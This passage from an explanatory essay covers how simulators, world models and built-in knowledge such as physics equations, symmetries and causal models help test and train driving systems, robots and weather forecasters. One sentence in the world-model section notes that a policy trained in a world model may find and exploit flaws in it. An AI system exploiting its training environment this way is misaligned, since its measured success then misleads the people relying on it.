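A simulator can also test a car on events that almost never happen. Suppose that on one trip in a million a cyclist runs a red light in front of the car, and that the car hits the cyclist half the time. Ten million simulated trips will include about ten such cyclists and five crashes, give or take two, so they provide only a rough estimate of the crash rate.

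Suppose the simulator sends the cyclist on one trip in a thousand, which is a thousand times the real rate. Ten million trips will contain about 10,000 cyclists and 5,000 crashes. If each crash counts as one thousandth of a crash, the total is still five, but the typical error falls from about 45% to 1.4%. A tester who can accept an error of about 45% needs only 10,000 trips instead of ten million.

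Statisticians call this importance sampling. In general, if $p(x)$ is the real probability of a trip $x$ and $q(x)$ is its probability in the simulator, then

$$\text{crash rate} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if trip $i$ ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. For trips with the cyclist, the weight $p/q$ is one thousandth. For the others it is about 1.001, because they are slightly rarer in the simulator than in reality.

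The method needs $q(x)$ to be above zero for every trip that could end in a crash. If the simulator contains no cyclists, the estimate leaves out crashes with cyclists, and the result won't show that they are missing. The tester also has to get the real probabilities from real-world data. If cyclists run the light ten times as often as the tester assumed, the estimate for these crashes will be ten times too low, however many trips the simulator runs.

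Real traffic involves many decisions by many drivers, and the weight of a trip is the product of the ratios for all those decisions. If a trip has 100 decisions with ratios of either 0.9 or 1.1, the weight could be anywhere between about 0.00003 and 14,000. A few trips would then largely determine the result. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* by leaving nearly all the traffic unchanged. They only made a selected car, at a selected moment, more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. A reinforcement learning program chose the moments, and it could learn to do so only after the team removed the uneventful driving, which made up over 99% of the data.

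Feng and colleagues needed an average of 91,000 simulated drives, each along 400 metres of two-lane motorway, to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. They would have needed 190 million with ordinary simulation. They also tested a real car on two tracks while feeding virtual traffic into its software, and needed 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other instead of more than 20 million. The simulator varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, so the estimates left out bad weather and roadworks.

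The same research group has since built a simulated town with roundabouts and traffic lights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* that the town's simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. They used the town to test Autoware, an open-source driving system, and estimated that it would crash about once every 330 miles, a thousand times as often as a human driver. The test also revealed that the car stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault the developers then fixed.

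There is little need for accelerated testing of a car that crashes every 330 miles, since ten ordinary drives of that length would make the problem obvious. The method is most useful for cars that are about as safe as human drivers, but Liu and colleagues didn't estimate a crash rate for such a car. Their match with Michigan's crash rate was also for people driving among other people, who may behave differently around a car with nobody in it.

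The tests also cover everyday driving. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) cites a finding that over 90% of crashes with automated vehicles happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. The researchers therefore added an assessment of 14 everyday skills, similar to a driving test. Autoware failed eight of them, and it hit the pedestrian in 79% of the cases where one crossed the road away from a crossing.

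### Do world models predict what really happens?

Waymo (2026) announced its own world model in February 2026, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Genie learned from a huge and varied set of videos, so Waymo's version can show situations its cars have never met, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. It generates lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, rearrange the other road users, or turn someone's dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded there. They can also replay a moment when the car gave way and test whether it could safely have gone first.

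The announcement includes many examples but no comparison with real driving. Waymo's good safety record doesn't show whether the simulation is accurate, because the record reflects everything the company does, not just simulation. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) lists similar driving models, including GAIA-3 and OmniDreams. OmniDreams generates only what the sensors would pick up and leaves the traffic and physics to a conventional simulator, which limits how much the learned part can get wrong.

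In a more direct test, the Veo team ran eight versions of a robot policy in its world model and in more than 1,600 real trials. The world model ranked the versions well but underestimated how often they would succeed. It also correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause more trouble than a new background, which would cause more than a stray soft toy.

The most useful result concerned safety. In one generated scene, the team told the robot to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still inside. When the team rebuilt both scenes with props, the real robot made the same mistakes. Waiting for such mistakes to happen by accident would take a long time and might injure someone.

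World models also make a mistake that *ProWorld* (2026) calls interaction hallucination. For example, the gripper misses the cup in the generated video, but the cup rises anyway. This is probably because most recordings show successful attempts, in which an object nearly always rises after the gripper closes. *DreamTrue* (2026) found the same fault in existing world models and reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. However, it measured that error against a physics engine, so the result doesn't show how close the predictions are to reality. World models seem to need recordings of failures, which few people have collected.

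Papers usually report the correlation between predicted and real success rates, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. *ProWorld* reaches 0.95 for three policies on four tasks, and *PlayWorld* (2026), which learned from a robot playing by itself, reaches 0.88. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, but its test was easier because the world model received each policy's actual movements in advance, so errors in the generated images couldn't change those movements.

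A world model's predictions can correlate perfectly with real success rates and still be wrong. If three policies really succeed 40%, 60% and 80% of the time and the model predicts 20%, 30% and 40%, the correlation is exactly 1. Those predictions are good enough for choosing the best policy, the use that *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, emphasises, but not for deciding whether that policy is safe to sell.

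World models can even rank robot policies in the wrong order. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some reversed the order of two policies when they ran with only two refinement steps per prediction. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misjudge one that gets into new situations or exploits a flaw in the model. The danger is greater in training than in testing, because a policy that makes millions of attempts in a world model has far more chances to find such a flaw.

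### Only what somebody put in

A simulator can produce cases that nobody designed, even though, as critics often object, it contains only what its makers or its training data put into it. The rules of chess fit on a page but still lead to games that nobody has ever seen. Similarly, a simulator can combine 40 road layouts, 20 kinds of weather, 50 obstacles and 25 manoeuvres, 135 parts in all, into a million different scenes. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, three cars boxed in the car under test and caused a crash that no engineer had scripted.

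Simulators can therefore reveal unknown weaknesses in a car or robot, as long as situations built from known elements are enough to trigger them. The horse in fog is mostly such a case. A simulator can calculate how fog hides the horse and how long the car needs to brake, and it can repeat the encounter with a thousand horses at different distances.

Simulation can't be relied on to produce a mechanism that nobody put in. If a physics engine models friction but not stickiness, a spoon always drops when the gripper opens. Varying the friction won't make a honey-covered spoon stick to the gripper, so even a million hours of practice won't prepare the robot for that case. An engineer who has seen it happen once can add stickiness to the engine, and the robot can then practise with many different spoons.

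The limits of a world model are harder to see. Its training videos may well include honey, so it might get the spoon right even if nobody thought of that case. But it might also invent a result that looks just as convincing as a correct one. Waymo's elephant probably looks right because there are plenty of videos of elephants, but far fewer show an elephant deciding whether to charge a car. Without real examples, nobody can check whether the simulated elephant behaves like a real one.

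Sometimes the people building a simulation know all the mechanisms and still leave one out. A simulation of one car at one dark traffic light, however realistic, would have missed the queue for remote help in the San Francisco power cut, but a crude simulation of several hundred cars and a few dozen staff would have shown it quickly.

Simulators also can't determine how often things happen in the real world. If drivers in thick fog tend to crash through fences and let horses out, a simulator that treats fog and loose horses as unrelated will put them together too rarely. Only records from real roads can show how often the two coincide.

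## Does built-in knowledge reduce the data a system needs?

An engineer who adds stickiness to a physics engine teaches the robot about honey through simulated practice. Engineers can also build knowledge into the learner itself, so it has less to learn from examples. For instance, they can give it an equation for friction, or design a network that predicts the same energy for a molecule however it is rotated.

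### Why every learner has to assume something

Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that determine how a learner generalises beyond its data. A learner needs some bias, because without any it could only guess about cases it hasn't seen. Suppose a warehouse handles eight kinds of parcel, and a learner has been told whether each of six kinds is fragile. Four rules fit this data: both of the other kinds are fragile, neither is, only the first is, or only the second is. Any prediction about one of these two kinds is correct under two of the rules and wrong under the other two. If the rules are equally likely, the learner will be right half the time, the same as if it had been told nothing.

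David Wolpert proved a general version of this in 1996, the no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems, every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) points out that the argument assumes all possible distributions are equally likely, much as Nickel's theorem about film ratings assumes all consistent tables are equally likely. In practice, a learner's success depends on how well its assumptions match the problems it faces. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a formula for this relationship.

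The no free lunch theorem doesn't show that each task needs its own expert assumptions. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that one very general assumption, a preference for simple patterns, helps with many different tasks. If labels are random, the chance that any program can compress the list of labels by 21 bits or more is less than one in a million. Real labels compress by far more than that, so real problems are nothing like a random draw from all possible problems. Goldblum and colleagues also fed tables of advert clicks and airline delays into networks designed for photographs, and the networks still preferred the correct labels to random ones. Some assumption is unavoidable, but whether adding specific knowledge is worthwhile depends on how much data it saves.

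### One equation and two falling objects

Suppose two learners have to predict how far a steel ball falls in three seconds, but they have measurements only from the first second. The first learner has no equation. It joins neighbouring measurements with straight lines, and beyond the last one it carries on in the same direction. The second knows that the distance is

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\,g\,t^2$$

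and has to estimate only the constant $g$. The ball falls 4.9 metres in the first second, so $g$ is 9.8, and the second learner predicts a fall of 44.1 metres after three seconds. That is right, apart from a little air resistance. If the measurement is 1% too high, the prediction is 1% too high as well.

The first learner predicts 22.5 metres if its last two measurements are at 0.8 and 1 second. A thousand measurements from the first second would describe that second very precisely but raise the prediction only to about 24.5 metres. Even this learner makes an assumption, because the measurements don't justify extending the line through the last two points.

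Now they try a shuttlecock, which air resistance keeps from falling faster than about 6.8 metres a second. It falls 3.8 metres in the first second, so the second learner concludes that $g$ is about 7.6 and predicts a fall of 34.1 metres, twice the true distance.

| Fall after three seconds | Steel ball | Shuttlecock |
|---|---|---|
| True distance | 44.1 m | 17.1 m |
| Prediction without the equation | 22.5 m | 15.5 m |
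| Prediction with the equation | 44.1 m | 34.1 m |

A second measurement would have revealed the mistake. With $g$ at 7.6, the equation predicts a fall of 0.95 metres in half a second, but the shuttlecock falls 1.13 metres. An engineer who saw the mismatch could add a term for air resistance and estimate two constants instead of one. The equation greatly reduces the data the engineer needs, but the engineer should still take some extra measurements to check it.

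### Symmetries, equations, causes and rules

Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, and covering every orientation at intervals of about ten degrees would take roughly 15,000 rotated copies of each molecule. An equivariant network has the symmetry built in. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024) says that such a network "does not have to learn the symmetry structure from data". In 2022, Simon Batzner and colleagues trained one on 133 arrangements of water and ice. It predicted forces more accurately, but energies less accurately, than an earlier model trained on 133,500 arrangements. The two models also differed in other ways, so symmetry may not explain all of the thousandfold reduction in data.

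Developers can also add an equation to the training objective. For the falling ball, a physics-informed network $f$ would minimise

$$\sum_i \big(f(t_i) - d_i\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j \big(f''(s_j) - g\big)^2.$$

The first sum measures how far the network's predictions are from the recorded distances $d_i$. The second measures how far its acceleration $f''$ is from $g$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second sum. The times $s_j$ can include the third second, because checking the equation there doesn't require a measurement.

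Maziar Raissi and colleagues used this method in 2019 on a simulated flow past a cylinder. Their network used 5,000 velocity measurements, 1% of those available, to estimate one unknown constant to within 0.1% and another to within 5%. It also estimated the pressure pattern without any pressure readings. Raissi's team didn't report how many measurements a network without the equations would have needed, and such a network couldn't have inferred the pressure at all. But the extra term can make training harder. In 2021, Aditi Krishnapriyan and colleagues found that physics-informed networks could learn how a slow wave moves but failed on a fast one, even though the networks were large enough to represent the solution.

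Causal models save data when only part of the world changes. Suppose a clinic sees ten diseases and ten symptoms, and an epidemic makes one disease more common, but each disease still causes the same symptoms. A model that predicts symptoms from diseases has to re-estimate only nine numbers, the new frequencies of nine diseases, because the frequencies add up to 100% and the tenth follows from the rest. A model that predicts diseases from symptoms has to re-estimate 99. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues tested this idea in 2019 with two simulated variables. The model with the right causal direction adapted with fewer examples, but its advantage shrank as more examples arrived.

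That experiment is artificial, and measurements of how much data causal models save in large real systems are hard to find. Records alone can't supply the causal knowledge, as the causal hierarchy theorem shows, but a learner can get it from experiments or from text about experiments. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that any agent that copes with a wide enough range of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model. Their proof doesn't imply that engineers have to build that model in.

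Neuro-symbolic systems combine learned perception with explicit rules. To answer "How many red cubes are left of the sphere?", a network identifies the objects in a picture, and a small program then selects the red cubes, checks which are left of the sphere, and counts them. Jiayuan Mao and colleagues built a system of this kind in 2019. With a tenth of the usual training pictures, it answered 98.9% of questions correctly, compared with about 68% for the best rival. When trained on all the pictures, the best systems did about equally well. The test used computer-drawn shapes, and a short list of operations was enough to answer every question, but nobody has such a list for a busy street.

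### A forecaster that has never seen a strong storm

Weather forecasting is a better test of built-in knowledge because systems based on physics and systems that learn from data can be compared on the same task every day. Conventional forecasts calculate the movement of the atmosphere from physical equations. AI forecasters such as FourCastNet learn it from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, so they also benefit from physics through their training data.

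Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether FourCastNet could forecast storms stronger than any it had trained on. They started with ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 and removed every sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly the storms in categories 3 to 5 of the five-point hurricane scale, along with a quarter of the data. A control set of the same size kept all the strong storms. Two more sets each left out the strong storms of only one ocean basin.

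The team trained five models on each of the five datasets, each from a different random starting point. They then tested the models on 20 category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa.

| Missing from the training data | Forecasts of category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, but no strong storms | About the same |
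| Strong tropical storms everywhere | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms in the Western Pacific only | Storms there strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Strong storms in the North Atlantic only | The same in the North Atlantic |

The models trained without any strong tropical storms seemed to pull their forecasts back towards the weaker storms in their training data. When a forecast started from a very strong storm, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they forecast a category 3 storm instead of a category 5. They were about as accurate as the other models on ordinary weather, so this problem did not show up in the usual scores.

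The training data still contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these didn't help. Such storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw it from the heat released when water vapor condenses. Storms in another tropical basin did help, because they work in the same way. In the Western Pacific, the models trained without any strong storms from that basin did about as well as the fully trained ones on three of 13 storms. They did worse on the other ten, perhaps because their training data contained fewer strong storms in total.

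Sun and colleagues checked whether forecasts obeyed one basic physical law, the balance between wind and pressure in a cyclone. The forecasts broke it whether or not the models had trained on strong storms, but the models that had trained on them still forecast category 5 storms reasonably well. Forcing a network to obey this law might therefore not be enough to make it forecast kinds of storms missing from its training data. However, the experiment used only one fairly early model, and the strongest training storms were about two categories weaker than the test storms.

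A storm in Dubai in April 2024 fits these findings. It brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, while the most in the AI models' training data for the area was 33 mm. GraphCast and AIFS, two newer AI forecasters, predicted it up to eight days ahead. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to similar storms elsewhere in the training data that brought as much rain or more, and found no sign that the models had extrapolated from weaker local storms. The evidence is less direct than in the cyclone experiment, because retraining these models from scratch would have cost too much. It does show that, for a global model, an event missing from one region's training data is a very different problem from an event missing from all of the training data.

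### Does physics still win on record weather?

In April 2026, built-in knowledge seemed to reduce the data a system needs. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European weather centre ECMWF. Most of the AI models did better than HRES over all days, but HRES did better at nearly every forecast length on days when a place broke its record for heat, cold or wind. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were capped.

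Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this compared two different kinds of forecast. If a town is equally likely to reach 36°C or 42°C, a model that minimises squared error will forecast the average, 39°C, so it will never predict that a 40°C record will be broken. A single physics-based run predicts something like 36°C or 42°C, so it sometimes will.

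Newer AI models avoid the problem by producing dozens of possible forecasts, as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble does. Wessel and colleagues compared these ensembles on heat records set in 2022. Google's WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the physics-based ensemble three days ahead. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than all 50 of ECMWF's forecasts, while 9–17% were hotter than all of WeatherNext 2's. A simple statistical correction lowered ECMWF's share to 9–16%, but the corrected forecasts predicted too many records and still scored worse overall than WeatherNext 2.

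The AI models also did better when forecasts were checked against weather station temperatures. The results against ERA5 were mixed, because the two reconstructions of past weather often disagreed about whether a record had been broken. The comparison covers one year and only heat. It also counts records separately for each place, month and hour, so a record in one town may be ordinary weather in another. Wessel and colleagues accept that AI models may still have trouble extrapolating, but their result shows that this doesn't currently make AI forecasts of record heat worse than physics-based ones.

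Results for cyclones are similar. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted a storm's position better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but still underestimated the strongest winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a related system, WeatherNext Cyclones, whose training data also included a database of past cyclones. It predicted intensity better than HAFS, a specialised physics-based model with a far finer grid. In this case, adding data on past cyclones solved a problem that seemed to require more detailed physics.

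Combining the two approaches has worked very well. In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 studies, not including Wessel and colleagues' results. They conclude that physics-based models are still best at forecasting record-breaking weather, and that hybrids bring some of the largest and most consistent improvements. In one study of the July 2023 floods in northern China, a detailed physics-based model gave useful warnings of 400 mm of rain three days ahead. When an AI model supplied the large-scale weather around the region, the warnings were useful 8.5 days ahead. The hybrid drew on the strengths of both, since AI models tend to place weather systems well and physics-based models tend to get peak intensity right.

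The evidence that hybrids predict record-breaking events well is weaker. NeuralGCM calculates large-scale air movement from equations and learns the rest from data. In Wessel and colleagues' tests, it beat the physics-based ensemble at most levels of heat, but not significantly on records. But when *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) warmed NeuralGCM's simulated world uniformly by three or four degrees, a climate outside its training data, global temperature and rainfall changed much as they do in conventional climate models.

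Physics can also be used to generate training data. KIT (2026), the German university where Zhang works, lists simulated extremes as a possible remedy, and Sun and colleagues suggest using physics-based models to generate storms stronger than any on record. A learned generator may sometimes be able to produce such storms without physics. The one in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) produced rainstorms more severe than any in its training data and close in severity to the worst storms held out of training. But its users specify how long and intense a storm should be, and generating a storm to specification is easier than forecasting that a particular storm will become that intense.

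### Reasoning about an unfamiliar road

No equations predict what a frightened horse or a police officer will do, so self-driving developers have looked for another source of general knowledge. In 2023, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed "knowledge-driven" driving, in which a large language model uses knowledge from its training to reason about a scene. In one of their examples, a pickup truck carries traffic cones on its bed. A detector trained to stop for cones might brake, but the language model identified the cones as cargo and indicated that the car could drive on. When cones lay scattered on the road around the truck, the model's output called for caution.

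The same laboratory built DiLu, which stores past driving decisions and looks up similar ones before it acts. In a simple motorway simulator, DiLu with 40 stored experiences did at least as well as a reinforcement learning program trained for 600,000 episodes. That comparison leaves out the language model's own training on a vast amount of text, including many descriptions of driving. Its knowledge came from cheaper data that somebody else had already collected, as with the pretrained models that need only a few examples of a new task. The simulator also described each scene to the model in words, so the test didn't require DiLu to perceive the road for itself.

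In 2025, Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues tested 12 vision-language models on questions about real images of driving scenes. The models often gave plausible answers even when the images were badly degraded or missing, so they were relying on general knowledge about roads rather than on the images. A car that assumes a stationary school bus is probably parked because most are would make the same mistake that Waymo's cars made in Austin.

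NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, also from 2025, gives better evidence that reasoning helps. It writes a short explanation of the scene before it plans a path, and on difficult cases it planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that only planned. Each decision took 99 milliseconds, in which a car at motorway speed travels about three metres. But NVIDIA had to train it on driving data with written explanations, so general knowledge reduced the need for driving examples but did not remove it.

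### Forty years of writing knowledge down

Early AI researchers tried to supply nearly all of a system's knowledge by hand. Expert systems, programs that apply an expert's rules to a narrow job, could be very profitable. In the 1980s the computer maker Digital Equipment used one, XCON, to check that customers' orders contained all the right parts, and credited it with saving tens of millions of dollars a year. But engineers had to change as many as half of its thousands of rules each year because the products kept changing.

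An expert system could fail absurdly outside its narrow job. Douglas Lenat's favourite example was a skin disease program that would diagnose measles when given the details of a rusty car. Lenat thought such programs lacked common sense, and in 1984 he started a project, Cyc, to write it down as facts, such as that people stay dead once they have died. According to a 2025 history by Yuxi Liu, Cyc grew to about 30 million statements, cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years of work.

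That comes to about $7 a statement, which is not outrageous. But Lenat had hoped that the system would become able to learn the rest by itself, and it never did. Language models acquired much of the same everyday knowledge from text within a few years, though less reliably. In 2023, shortly before Lenat died, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed using Cyc's explicit reasoning to check what a language model produces. Proof checkers now do this in mathematics, where the rules are few and exact.

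Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) generalizes from this history. It argues that when researchers build their own understanding into a system, this helps at first and is satisfying to them. Progress then levels off, and a general method that can use more computing power overtakes their approach. Sutton's examples include chess, where deep search beat programs built around human strategy, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat those built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. He concludes that researchers should build in only general methods, chiefly search and learning, and have the system use them to acquire the knowledge itself.

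Human knowledge has played a larger part in AI's successes than Sutton's essay suggests. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched enormous numbers of positions, but it evaluated them using about 8,000 features that its designers had largely built by hand. In a reply to Sutton, the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that people had also designed the convolutional networks that took over image recognition. These networks apply the same small filter everywhere in a picture, because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears. Brooks also pointed to the human effort that goes into preparing datasets.

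Probably the most useful reply came from Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, who argued that a learner needs few human assumptions when it has enough data but has to rely on them when it doesn't. Sutton's examples come from fields where data or practice became plentiful. A chess program can easily play itself millions of times, but only because somebody has given it the rules.

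### When data catch up

In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which have far fewer built-in assumptions about images. The transformers did somewhat worse after training on 1.3 million photographs but better after training on 300 million. The convolutional networks' assumptions made up for a lot of data, but they gave no advantage once enough data was available.

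Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game, so DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero could get eight training positions from every one it played. Its successor, AlphaZero, didn't use this symmetry because chess lacks it, but still won 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. An eightfold saving in data wasn't essential because a program can easily generate more games by playing itself. The same saving would be very valuable for a robot if every training example took a person's time.

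If data always catch up, specific knowledge is only a temporary aid, and many researchers expect this even for exact symmetries. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* found that ordinary networks could match symmetric ones if they trained on rotated copies and had enough computing power. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, report the opposite for forces between atoms. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples and found that error fell as a power of the computing used,

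$$L \propto C^{-\gamma},$$

with a larger exponent $\gamma$ for networks with more symmetry built in. Suppose one network has an exponent of 0.2 and another 0.3. A thousand times more computing cuts the first network's error by a factor of 4 and the second's by a factor of 8, so the gap widens with scale instead of closing. Merely penalising a network for breaking the symmetry didn't give the same benefit.

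The two results may differ because of the networks they compared. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out ordinary transformers, the strongest general-purpose alternative, because they were unstable in tests. Their networks also had to fit on a single graphics processor, and nobody knows whether the trend continues in much larger networks. Still, their result makes sense for this kind of knowledge. The laws of physics don't depend on which way a molecule faces, so a larger network gains nothing from being free to learn otherwise. By contrast, rules of thumb about chess are only roughly true, and a program that has to follow them can't improve beyond them.

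The same distinction applies to physics-based weather forecasts. The equations of motion are very accurate, but the forecast grid is too coarse to calculate what happens in clouds, soil and air near the ground, so forecasts also need simplified formulas for these. Wessel and colleagues note that these formulas constrain ECMWF's forecasts of surface temperature, while AI models can learn a better fit. NeuralGCM's designers therefore kept the equations and replaced the formulas with a neural network.

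Even rough built-in knowledge can help for a while. Goldberg's engineering-first robots depend on it to become useful enough to collect data, and engineers can replace a hand-built part once a learned one does better. Waymo has replaced many of its small programs this way. It still checks planned paths against physical limits and traffic law. Engineers know these exactly, and a car would have to break them many times to learn them from experience.
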